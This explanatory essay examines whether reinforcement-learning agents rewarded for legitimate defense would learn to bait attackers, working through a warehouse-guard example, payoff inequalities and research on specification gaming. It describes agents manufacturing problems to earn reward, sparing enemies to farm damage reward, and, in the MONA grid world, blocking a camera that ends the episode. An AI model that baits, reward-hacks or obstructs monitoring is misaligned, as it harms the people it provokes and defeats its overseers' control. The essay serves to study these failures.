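# Whether agents rewarded for legitimate defense would learn to bait adversaries

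## What baiting is, and how a rule about defense enters training

Some proposed rules for AI agents forbid force, or intrusion into other people's property and computers, except in defense. For example, a guard agent that controls a warehouse's gate, lights and patrol robot might be allowed to use the robot to restrain an intruder only after the intruder attacks. Suppose the agent learned its behavior by trial and error and was rewarded each time it restrained an attacker. Nights with an attack may then bring it more reward than nights without one, and it can make an attack more likely by leaving the gate ajar or switching off a light. *Baiting* means making another party's attack more likely because the attack unlocks a permission or a reward. Whether training would produce a guard that baits is an open question, and few experiments test it directly.

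### How a guard learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes the usual formal setting, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situation as the agent perceives it), the actions open to the agent in each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another (transition probabilities), and a function that attaches a reward to each step. For the guard, a state might be "gate open, one person at the fence" and an action might be "switch on the floodlight". The transition probabilities cover what the person at the fence does next. The guard can therefore learn from repeated experience which states tend to follow its actions, without a theory of intruders.

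A *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that the agent ends up with. Training searches for a policy with a high *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole run, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^n r_n$$

$G$ is the return, $r_0$ is the reward for the current step, $r_1$ is the reward for the next step, and so on to the end of the run. $Q(s,a)$ is the average return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the best policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 five steps away is worth about 5.9 now if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 0.3 if $\gamma = 0.5$. Discounting matters for baiting because an agent that sets bait usually gives up some reward now and gains reward only later, if at all.

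Q-learning, the method Alcaraz uses, keeps an estimate of $Q$ for every state and action and corrects the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The large bracket holds the difference between the value the agent has just found and the value it expected, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference each update closes. Because the formula includes the next state $s'$, value spreads from later states to earlier ones. If restraining an attacker earns a reward, the state "under attack" gains value. After more runs, the state just before it gains value too, and eventually so does the action that brought the attack on, such as leaving the gate open, even if no one wrote a reward for that action.

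The agent does have to try baiting, though. *Exploration* is the part of training in which the agent takes actions it does not yet rate as best, typically at random, to find out what they lead to. A guard that has never left the gate open has no useful estimate of how much reward doing so would bring.

### Three forms of the rule

"Force only in defense" can enter this machinery in three places, and the incentive depends on the place.

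A bare permission changes the list of available actions. The guard has no "restrain" option until an intruder attacks. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, $\mathbf{F}(\text{force})$ denotes the prohibition and $\mathbf{P}(\text{force} \mid \text{attack})$ denotes the permission, which holds only given an attack. When the attack comes, the exception *defeats* the norm, meaning the norm stops applying and force no longer counts as a violation. The permission carries no reward of its own, so it affects the guard's return only if force helps achieve something else that is rewarded, such as an empty yard by morning.

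Rewarding successful defense changes the reward function so that the guard receives, say, +10 whenever it repels, stops or punishes an attack, and nothing on a quiet night. A designer could reasonably choose this form because the guard has to learn to deal with intruders, and it can't learn that on quiet nights. But this form also ties the guard's reward most directly to attacks.

A rule about defense can also change the reward function by removing a penalty. The guard can use force at any time and normally loses 10 points for it, but after an attack it loses nothing. If clearing the yard by force earns 3 points, unprovoked force nets −7 and force after an attack nets +3. Although defense earns no bonus, the attack is worth 10 points to a guard that wants to use force anyway. Alcaraz discusses a small published example in which a "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat ghosts except to protect itself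 when it is next to an orange one, though every ghost still carries points. He classes bringing about such an exception in order to do what the norm forbids as *norm avoidance*.

### Where such rules arise

One source is a line of work on boundaries. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) defines a boundary as the layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, the fence around a yard, a firewall or a national border. He argues from bargaining theory that two parties can negotiate sensibly only if each has a fallback that the other cannot spoil. Boundaries protect that fallback, which for many people is to go home and mind their own business. Critch applies this to AI and argues that the risk of human extinction depends very much on whether the boundaries of bodies, minds and territories hold.

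He states no exception for defense there, though one of his examples comes close. Both sides go home if a negotiation breaks down in the ordinary way, but if one side makes an unacceptable threat, the other may have the police arrest the person who made it. The threat allows a response that would otherwise be ruled out.

The exception becomes hard to avoid once an AI has to protect boundaries as well as respect them. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces a comment in which the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) says his favorite target for advanced AI is to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". An AI with that job will sooner or later have to cross an attacker's boundary. One commenter on the compilation objected to any flat rule against interference, arguing that killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated his boundaries but most moral outlooks would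 endorse it.

In a more recent proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) applies the permission to war. He imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, whose job is limited to keeping the peace. For example, if Russia prepares to invade Poland, the system first tells Russia that the invasion will fail. If Russia goes ahead, the system destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman would also let the system stop others from building rivals to it, so the permission is not purely defensive. He assumes that its builders already know how to align it, so he does not discuss how a reward scheme might affect it.

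All these proposals need a test for what counts as an attack, and physical contact is not an adequate one. Critch's formal treatment, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), divides the world into an organism's interior, its environment, and a boundary with two parts, one that carries perceptions inward and one that carries actions outward. Outside influence that bypasses perception breaches the boundary, but Critch does not count every crossing as a violation. When two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, they cross each other's boundaries, but each does so in accordance with the other's own way of making decisions. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the human example of an overzealous protector who would stop a surgeon's knife even though the patient had agreed to the operation. Similarly, if the guard's own policy opened the gate, it is less clear that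 a person who walks in has violated anything, and a rule that permits force after any crossing would not distinguish that person from someone who broke in.

The other source is network defense, where researchers already train defenders with rewards, though not all the schemes in use reward defense itself. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes a simulated hospital network whose defender receives +1 when two entry machines have seen no failed remote logins for five seconds, and −1 when those machines are under attack. The defender is therefore rewarded for the absence of attacks. It also has no chance to learn how to draw one, because the testbed launches the attack at the start of every episode regardless of what the defender does. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), another simulation of network attack and defense, every defender averaged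 a return below zero. With no false alerts, a rule-of-thumb defender averaged about −6,100 and one that did nothing averaged about −81,000, which suggests that a defender there can limit its losses but does not gain from attacks. A scheme that rewarded each repelled intrusion would differ from both of these.

### What counts as baiting

An action counts as bait only if it raises the chance of an attack and is in the agent's policy because of the payoff or permission that follows the attack.

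The forms baiting can take follow from a list in *Protecting agent boundaries*, a short post on how to keep people safe. According to the post, a boundary gives way only when there is a threat, the threat meets its target, and the target fails to defend itself. The post derives protections from these conditions, and reversing those protections gives kinds of bait.

- Provoking creates the threat: the guard shines its floodlight into a loiterer's face until he swings at the robot.
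- Placing oneself in the way arranges the meeting: the robot parks in the only gap in the fence, so that a trespasser who wants to leave has to push past it.
- Leaving a tempting opening makes success look easy, as with an unlocked gate.
- Feigning injury does the same by another route: the robot drags a wheel as though it had broken down.

The guard needs only the attempt. In the last two forms the weakness can be entirely for show.

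Deterrence uses the same capacity for force as baiting, but to make attacks less likely. Neyman's system announces its strength before it acts, and *Protecting agent boundaries* lists a prior commitment to retribution among the ways to prevent planned attacks. A guard that benefits from attacks would do better to hide its strength, so a change from warning to concealment is one sign of baiting to watch for. A commenter on the same post raised a broader worry, that people end up using defensive power to strike inside someone else's boundary, as they have with nearly all weapons. The post's author shared the worry but pointed to encryption, which protects its owner without giving them a way to attack. A guard with only protections of this kind has no force that an attack would permit it to use, although it could still be rewarded for repelling the attack.

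Accidental provocation is harder to separate from baiting, because the two can look the same on any single night. The guard may use the floodlight only to see, even though it angers people. One test is to retrain the guard so that it gains nothing from attacks, with everything else unchanged. If it still shines the floodlight in people's faces, the gain from attacks did not cause the behavior.

Sometimes the people in charge approve a lure. Network defenders, for example, set up decoy servers that have no real use except to attract intruders. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model wrote the rewards for a defending agent, and one version gave a high incentive for placing decoys. The simulated attacker, which followed fixed rules and did not learn, acted on some of them. A police sting is similar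 when a superior has authorized it. An approved lure still deceives its target and may use the same technique as baiting, but whoever answers for the guard asked for it and knows about it. It also matters exactly what is rewarded. The agent in that experiment had an incentive to place decoys, and an incentive for each hit on a decoy would have come closer to rewarding attacks.

The guard can learn to bait without intending to, or even representing the intruder as someone it could tempt. Suppose that during training it leaves the gate open on random nights, that attacks occur on three in ten of those nights and one in ten of the others, and that it earns 10 points for each attack it repels. If it repels every attack, it earns an average of 3 points a night with the gate open and 1 with it shut, before discounting and any damage. The update rule will push the estimated value of opening the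 gate above that of shutting it, and the guard will come to leave the gate open. Alcaraz holds that artificial agents cannot have insincere intentions. Even if that is wrong about more capable systems, the arithmetic still holds, because training selects behavior by its return, and baiting can earn a higher return whether or not the agent intends it.

### Where opinions divide

On one view, a guard will learn to bait whenever it can expect a higher return with an attack than without one, though people disagree about how often that is the case once the guard has to bear its own damage and the risk of losing. Skeptics accept that the incentive exists but think training would seldom lead to baiting, because the guard must stumble on it while exploring and must face a *responsive opponent*, one whose choice to attack depends on what the guard does. Others think designers can write the rule so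 that baiting does not raise the guard's return, for instance by withholding the defense exception from a guard that provoked the attack. That requires a judge, human or automatic, who can tell who started the fight, and the behavior of a guard that has learned to feign injury is unreliable evidence. Nearly all the direct evidence on baiting comes from small games, and it is unclear how much of it applies to agents that defend real networks or to language models trained on a lot of text about traps.

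## The view that baiting follows wherever being attacked pays

The reasoning behind this view is about a decade old, though it began with an example about cleaning rather than attacks. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined how an office-cleaning robot would behave under various rewards. If it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The robot needs no malice to do this, because to the agent a loophole is part of how the environment works, and using it is as valid a strategy as any other.

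A guard that earns a bonus for repelling attacks is in nearly the same position as a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes. Its owner wants a quiet warehouse, just as an office manager wants a clean floor, but the guard and the robot are rewarded for dealing with problems, so they can earn more when there are more problems. Unlike the robot, which can tip over a bin by itself, the guard needs someone else to attack.

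Amodei and colleagues traced many such failures to a few general causes, including Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking success once someone optimizes for it. The number of attacks a guard repels is evidence of its quality only as long as the guard has no influence over how many occur.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 real examples of agents that scored well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. In the best known, a boat in the video game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along a race course. It circled repeatedly in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

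The boat's points were a *shaping reward*, which a designer adds for intermediate steps because the agent reaches the real goal too rarely to learn from it. A bonus for each repelled attack often has the same purpose. Krakovna and colleagues warn that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent loses the reward it gained for entering a situation when it leaves, so going in circles gains it nothing. A defense bonus is not potential-based unless the guard loses a matching amount when the attack begins.

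The view has since become stronger. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers and conclude that designers should expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes, and should keep distrusting a new one even after extensive testing. They also argue that large models trained on internet text have the same problem and can make it worse.

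Collections like these can't show how common the problem is, because they include the surprising runs and leave out those in which the agent did what its designers hoped. They do show that agents can learn such strategies in ordinary training without anyone prompting them to. The argument that agents would learn to bait in particular depends on some arithmetic.

### When a bait pays

Suppose an attack comes with probability $p$ if the guard does nothing special and with probability $q$ if it sets a bait. The bait costs the guard $c$. Let $A$ be the guard's expected return if an attack comes, and $N$ its expected return if none comes. Without the bait, the guard can expect $pA + (1-p)N$. With the bait, it can expect $qA + (1-q)N - c$. Subtracting one from the other shows that baiting pays when

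$$(q - p)(A - N) > c$$

The term $A - N$ is the *net value of being attacked*, and $q - p$ is the guard's influence over the attacker.

Now take a guard that defends successfully nine times in ten. It earns a bonus $b$ of 10 for each success and loses 20 for each failure, and every fight costs it 1 in wear and damage. A quiet night brings nothing, so $N = 0$ and

$$A - N = 0.9b - 0.1 \times 20 - 1 = 0.9b - 3 = 6$$

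If leaving the gate open raises the chance of an attack from 0.1 to 0.6 and carries a penalty of 1, the guard's expected return per night rises by $0.5 \times 6 - 1 = 2$, from 0.6 to 2.6.

Without the bonus, $A - N$ is −3, so being attacked leaves the guard worse off. No bait can benefit the guard, however little effort it takes or however well it attracts attacks. The guard would do better to put a little effort into deterrence.

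| Bonus | Net value of being attacked | Gain from opening the gate, before its cost of 1 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1.5 | Gate shut |
| 3.33 | 0 | 0 | Gate shut |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Gate shut |
| 5.56 | 2 | 1 | No difference |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | Gate open |

With a bonus between about 3.3 and 5.6, the guard gains from any attack that happens but would lose overall by giving up 1 to open the gate and cause one. This range is still not fully safe, because the guard could bait attackers through neglect. With a bonus of 5, for example, it has no reason to report a broken lamp by the fence, since leaving the lamp broken could attract an attack and saves the effort of reporting it.

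The guard's skill matters as much as the bonus. If $s$ is the chance that it wins a fight and the bonus stays at 10, then $A - N = 30s - 21$. A guard that wins 75 percent of its fights gains only 1.5 from an attack, too little to justify opening the gate, while one that wins 90 percent gains 6. A designer could therefore create a motive to bait by training the guard to fight better, without changing the rule. Baiting may also raise $s$, since the guard chooses the place and time and an open gate may attract less careful intruders. The inequality uses the same $A$ for every attack, so it probably understates the motive.

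If the owner counts all the guard's costs but gives no credit for repelled attacks, the shut gate is worth −0.3 a night and the open gate −2.8, so the bonus has reversed the owner's ranking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a similar reversal for a household robot that can clean either an attic and a bedroom, truly worth 1 and 1.5, or a kitchen worth 3. If the designer scores every room as 1, the robot wrongly prefers the attic and bedroom. But if the kitchen is worth only 2, the same scores lead to the right choice. A defense bonus is a similarly crude score, and in the guard example it does no harm until it reaches about 5.6.

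The two factors on the left of the inequality reflect a more general result in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which draws decision problems as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The paper proves that, in such a diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control an event only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that event, to its utility (here, its return). In the paper's example, a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may have an incentive to change users' opinions, because the posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. For the guard, the chain runs from the gate to the attack to the return. If the gate has no effect on attackers, $q - p$ is zero and the first link is missing. If the guard's return is the same with or without an attack, $A - N$ is zero and the second link is missing.

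The diagrams can't replace the arithmetic, though. Everitt and colleagues note that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and in this case they don't show its direction either. The diagram for a guard without a bonus has the same chain of arrows, but that guard would use its influence to keep attackers away.

How often real designers make $A - N$ positive is a separate question. In network defense, the usual baseline in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) is an agent that receives only penalties, so it gains nothing from being attacked as long as attacks bring on those penalties. The researchers then added positive rewards to see whether the agent would learn better. This is sensible, but a large enough reward for the wrong event could make $A - N$ positive.

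### Permission without a bonus

Many proposed rules contain no bonus. With $b = 0$, the guard again gets −3. Permission alone lets it limit its losses but gives it no incentive to seek an attack, unless the permitted force yields something its reward already favors.

It is easy to supply such a thing. Suppose the guard also earns reward for the equipment the warehouse holds, and the rule lets it impound the van of anyone it restrains. If a van is worth 10 points and the guard seizes one each time it wins, then

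$$A - N = 0.9 \times 10 - 3 = 6$$

The open gate again brings in 3 at a cost of 1, although nobody wrote a reward for defense. Territory or the removal of a competitor could take the van's place. The guard with a bonus and the guard with a van have the same incentive, but an auditor who reads only the reward function would find the bonus at once and could easily miss the van.

The motive to bait depends on how much an attack adds to what the guard could get without one. If the guard could acquire equally useful equipment on a quiet night for 4 points, $N$ would rise to 6 and the motive would disappear. Similarly, having the 10-point penalty waived is worth the full 10 only to a guard that would use force despite the penalty. A guard that gains 3 from clearing the yard would not do so under the penalty, so the attack is worth 3 to it. Alcaraz, who likens norm avoidance to reward hacking, gives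 his Pac-Man this kind of motive. Neyman's peacekeeping system, which may destroy an aggressor's weapons, would have such a motive only if it also benefited from a disarmed rival in some other way.

An experiment with a game called Gathering suggests that removing a rival can be enough of a reward for agents to learn to attack. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), two agents collected apples worth one point each. Either could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while but earned no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or where removal lasted a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. Removing the rival let an agent take all the apples, which is worth a lot only when there aren't enough for two.

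Agents in Gathering could fire first, so none had to provoke an attack before firing. The experiment therefore supports only part of the argument. It supports the claim that agents can learn to use force for what it brings them, even when the force itself is not rewarded. It also supports the point about $A - N$, since agents used the same beam much less, under the same rules, when removing a rival was worth little.

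*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) complicates this a little. Gallego had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to play a version of Gathering and then revise them based on the results. When the models saw only the average reward, their programs included elaborate combat systems. When they also saw measures of equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and did not use the beam. The peaceful programs collected about as much as the combat programs (4.59 against 4.58 on Gallego's efficiency measure for Gemini, and 3.53 against 3.47 for Claude).

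All ten players ran the same program and the score was their average, so one player's gain from removing another raised the score little or not at all. The models wrote combat code anyway. The inequality specifies when aggression raises an agent's return, and a language model may also write aggressive code because such code is common in the games it has read about. But the models quickly dropped the combat once they saw other measures, even though their instructions still told them to maximize reward.

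### Keeping attackers in supply

Over many nights, a bonus for each attack gives the guard a reason to make sure there is always another one. Suppose it has just met a persistent intruder. It can hand the intruder to the police, which ends the matter, or drive the intruder off, in which case there is an 80 percent chance of another attempt the next night. Each attempt is worth 6 to the guard, and it discounts each later night by a factor of 0.9. If it always drives the intruder off, the whole series of attempts is worth

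$$V = 6 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{6}{1 - 0.72} \approx 21.4$$

The police option is worth 6, less than the series of attempts, so a guard that maximizes return will let the intruder go even if it never leaves a gate open. Without the bonus, each attempt lowers the guard's return by 3. The series is then worth about −10.7, and the guard should call the police the first time.

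Something very similar happened in training battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields, and one type of enemy can regrow its shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents that could have destroyed these units instead waited for the shields to recover and then damaged them again, repeatedly. The agents kept dangerous enemies alive because they could earn more reward by damaging them again.

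Dharna and colleagues also describe agents in a 2021 competition based on NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it out. Killing monsters was one of the ways to score points, and many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed whatever came along. The agents in both games are closer to the guard that lets an intruder go than to the one that opens the gate, because their enemies were hostile from the start. Neither case shows an agent provoking a party that would otherwise have left it alone.

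Baiting works only if the supply of attackers is renewable. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the CoastRunners boat would have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or a different layout of targets, and they conclude that designers have to examine a reward together with the environment. Similarly, a guard on an island with a single burglar could earn very little by releasing him if he would never come back, while a guard on a busy street has new burglars to catch every night.

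One possible remedy is to cap the reward. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the cap may need to apply to total reward rather than to each time step. In the guard's case, a limit of one bonus a night changes nothing if there is only one attack a night. A limit of one bonus a month would help, because the guard would lose 3 for each further attack that month and would start to deter them. The guard would still open the gate each month until it had collected the bonus.

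### What the argument assumes

The inequality identifies the policy with the higher return, but training only approximates such policies. Krakovna and colleagues expect better learning algorithms to come closer, because a very good one can find an intricate solution to a slightly faulty specification, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. Consistent with this, agents with larger neural networks learned to fire more in Gathering, apparently because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. But if the argument depends on capable learners, it is weaker as a prediction about the small agents in most experiments so far.

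Whether baiting is worthwhile also depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. If the attack comes five steps after the gate opens, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks an expected gain of 3 to about 1.8, which still exceeds the loss of 1 from baiting. A factor of 0.5 shrinks it to about 0.1, and baiting is no longer worthwhile. Agents in Gathering that gave more weight to later rewards also fired at each other more readily, except where apples were so abundant that the agents had no reason to compete for them.

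The attacker must respond to the bait. If an attack comes on schedule whatever the guard does, as in the simulated hospital network described earlier, $q = p$ and the guard has no incentive to bait, however large the bonus. An attacker can respond without learning, as the one in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* did when it acted on decoys. An attacker that does learn may be harder to bait for long, because $q$ will fall once intruders discover that the open gate is bait. In the example, the guard no longer gains from baiting when $q$ drops below about 0.27.

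There is some evidence that agents can learn to control whether their opponents attack, although it comes from a case where attacks hurt the agent. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some runs, and it could make a fireball vanish as it formed. Here $A - N$ was negative, and the agent reduced the rate of attack. If fireballs had earned it points, it might have learned to provoke more of them.

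But the agent had access to the imitation's internal state and was exploiting errors in the imitation, so the trick does not work in the real game. A guard can't see inside an intruder's mind, but it may not need to, because anyone can observe that an unlocked gate tempts people.

Finally, the argument assumes that baiting goes unpunished. A penalty for baiting adds to $c$ in proportion to the chance of being caught. The guard with a bonus of 10 gains 2 points by baiting, so a 10-point penalty would stop it only if it were caught at least one time in five. Replacing the bonus with a point deduction for harm would make $A - N$ negative, which would remove the incentive to bait even if nobody caught the guard opening the gate.

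## The view that training would seldom find baiting

An agent learns only from the rewards in the training episodes it has experienced, and skeptics argue that few of those episodes would show it that baiting increases its reward. They could mean that the agent would not discover baiting in a particular training run, or that even a more capable learner would not discover it. Most of the evidence supports only the claim about particular runs.

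### Stumbling on a bait

Opening a gate takes one action, so a guard that picks at random among ten actions will probably try it within a few nights. An elaborate bait is much harder to find. Suppose a bait works only if the guard dims the light, hides the robot, puts a crate in view, unlocks the gate and waits, in that order. If ten moves are equally likely at each step, the guard will make the right five once in 100,000 tries on average. After that many tries, there is still a 37 percent chance that it has never found the bait.

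Researchers call this kind of problem a combination lock. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains, an agent that moves at random learns nothing about the right sequence unless it gets every move right, so the number of tries it needs grows exponentially with the length of the lock.

*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) tested three learners on a hard version. The agent's first move sends it into one of two locks. From then on, one action in ten leads onward and the other nine lead to a dead state the agent can't leave. The locks end in rewards of 5 and 2. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each learner succeeded.

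| Learner | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO is a widely used *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly to make actions that turned out well more likely. The curiosity bonus adds reward for reaching unfamiliar states. PC-PG keeps a collection of earlier policies and rewards the agent for visiting states those policies seldom reached. The agents with the curiosity bonus often reached the end of one lock, kept returning to it and never checked the other. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), PPO with the same kind of bonus solved a similar lock at both 5 and 10 steps.

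The zeros in the top row support the skeptic's view, but only for plain PPO. Rarity only partly explains them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to the fact that each correct move in the lock slightly reduced the agent's reward, while the dead state did not. Baiting has the same problem, because the guard loses reward before it gains any.

Baiting would be much easier to find if each step drew some extra attacks by itself. If dimming the light brought a few more attacks, and hiding the robot brought a few more, the guard could learn the moves one at a time. With ten options at each of five points, it could test each option once in about 50 tries, instead of testing 100,000 combinations. In practice it would need some multiple of 50, because it would have to repeat each option to tell a real effect from luck. Many natural baits probably work like this, because each lapse in security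 makes a place slightly more tempting.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A language model's training text includes descriptions of traps, so the model doesn't begin with ten equally likely moves. If that text makes each of the bait's five moves 30 percent likely, the model will produce the whole bait about once in 400 tries.

Research on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains language models on problems with checkable answers, suggests how much this starting point matters. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared how many problems models solved at least once in $k$ attempts before and after such training. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics, logic,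 factual questions and code, with training mostly preserving the set of problems a model could already solve rather than expanding it.

The result of this comparison depends on how researchers run it. For one model, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found no overtaking on 1,000 problems when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but found statistically solid overtaking on the same problems when the limit was 32,000.

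If the pattern holds for baiting, which none of these experiments tested, training is unlikely to produce a bait that the original model would never try, but it could turn an occasional bait into a habit. Training can also miss rare behavior. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, describes problems that the original model can solve, but so rarely that a correct solution may not appear among the attempts sampled in training. Suppose a model baits once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 16 attempts at each task. A bait that works in only one task has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing each time that task is used. But if the same bait works in 10,000 different tasks, it will appear in about 160 of them in one pass through them all.

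A designer could also accidentally make baiting easier for training to find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has little to learn from if every sampled attempt fails, but argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model further. For the guard, some training nights might begin with the light already dim, the robot out of sight and the crate in view. Baiting would then take only two more moves, which random choice would find once in 100 tries.

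### Waiting for the payoff

Even a guard that has tried a bait may give it too little credit if the attack comes much later. With the open gate, the guard expects to gain 3 from the extra attacks and pays 1 at once. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the bait stops paying when

$$3 \times 0.99^n < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{\ln 3}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 109$$

So the guard has no incentive to bait if the payoff lies more than about 109 steps away. The length of this limit in time depends on the step length the designer chooses. If the guard acts every second, 109 steps take less than two minutes, and few burglars would arrive that soon. If it acts once an hour, they take about four and a half days. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 extends the limit to about 1,098 steps. A small reward along the way, perhaps for detecting a person at the fence, would shorten the wait for a reward.

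In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead an agent must look to learn tricks that take several steps, when no single step earns enough reward by itself. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in. There are two blocks, so an agent that first uses one to obstruct the camera can push in both. Agents that optimized only the next step, guided by an overseer's approval, pushed in one block as intended. As the researchers had agents optimize over more steps, the agents began to obstruct the camera.

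Delay mattered in this experiment even though the agent didn't have to find the trick by chance, since the researchers computed these policies from a complete table of states. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but so easy that its poor programs passed them. The model that optimized one step at a time also tried this during training but did not adopt it.

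Neither experiment has an attacker, but both involve an early move whose only benefit is a later reward, as baiting does. They suggest that the delay before the reward protects against baiting only while agents have short horizons. Farquhar and colleagues expect developers to train more powerful systems over longer horizons.

### Attackers that ignore the bait or learn from it

Many training environments use scripted attackers. Even a capable learner can't learn baiting from attackers that strike on a fixed schedule. But if a script attacks the least protected target, the guard can learn to control where it attacks, perhaps more easily than it could with a person, who might become suspicious.

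A guard trained only against fixed schedules has no experience of baiting, so it hasn't learned that baiting is a bad idea. If its learning stops before deployment, it may stay ignorant of baiting. *Two notions of a goal* points out that systems with a training cut-off act only after it, while continual learners, such as people, keep learning from feedback as they act. A guard that kept learning could discover baiting in its first month among real burglars.

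Attackers that learn pose a different difficulty for the guard. Suppose an attacker gains $g$ if it succeeds and loses $l$ if the guard restrains it. If the guard wins a fraction $s$ of fights, attacking is worthwhile only when

$$(1-s)g > sl$$

An attacker facing a guard that wins 90 percent of the time gains on average only if the prize is worth more than nine times the loss. If the prize is worth only four times the loss, an attacker who knows the odds will attack only if the guard wins less than 80 percent of the time. With the earlier bonus of 10, and a bait that raises the chance of attack by half, the guard must win about 77 percent of the time to gain from baiting on average. Both sides can therefore expect to gain only when the guard wins between 77 and 80 percent of the time, which leaves little room for baiting a well-informed attacker.

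Feigned weakness widens that range, because attackers act on the odds they perceive. If they catch on and the guard stops baiting, later attackers may start trusting open gates again, so baiting could come and go during training. If new attackers who know nothing of earlier ones kept arriving, baiting would continue to earn reward throughout. The skeptic's case is strongest when the same few attackers train alongside the guard for a long time and remember what happened to them.

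For a learner, a bait that is becoming less effective resembles an environment whose rules drift. *DARLING* (2026) uses a lock with drifting rules, in which an action that leads to one path 98 percent of the time gradually changes until it does so only 2 percent of the time. The lock has no opponent, but the guard would similarly need to notice the change and adapt.

### Learning to avoid fights first

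The previous examples gave the guard a 90 percent success rate, which a new guard wouldn't have. With a bonus of 10, the net value of being attacked was $30s - 21$, where $s$ is the guard's success rate. A new guard that wins half its fights loses 6 points on average from each attack, and it gains from being attacked only once it wins more than 70 percent of its fights.

The guard will therefore probably learn first that attacks are bad. It may then learn to prevent them by keeping the gate shut and the lights on. With few fights, it would have little chance to improve, and it may never become skilled enough to benefit from baiting.

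Agents do get stuck in this way. Agarwal and colleagues also used a task called MountainCar, in which an agent gets a small penalty for each push and 100 points for driving a car to the top of a hill. PPO quickly learned to do nothing, which avoids the penalty, and never improved on that. With the curiosity bonus, only some runs solved the task, while PC-PG solved it every time. *DARLING* gives the dead state of its lock a small steady reward to tempt agents to stop there. In the version in *ReversedQ* (2026), one lock gives a reward of 0.25 and the other 1, so an agent can settle for the smaller reward before it finds the larger one.

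Ordinary training practice could remove this protection. A designer who wants a competent guard will probably drill it on forced attacks until it wins 90 percent of them before letting it run the gate. The first attack it faces on the job is then worth 6 points on average, not −6. Drills against scripted attackers can therefore give a guard the skill that makes baiting rewarding later, even though they can't teach it to bait.

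### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

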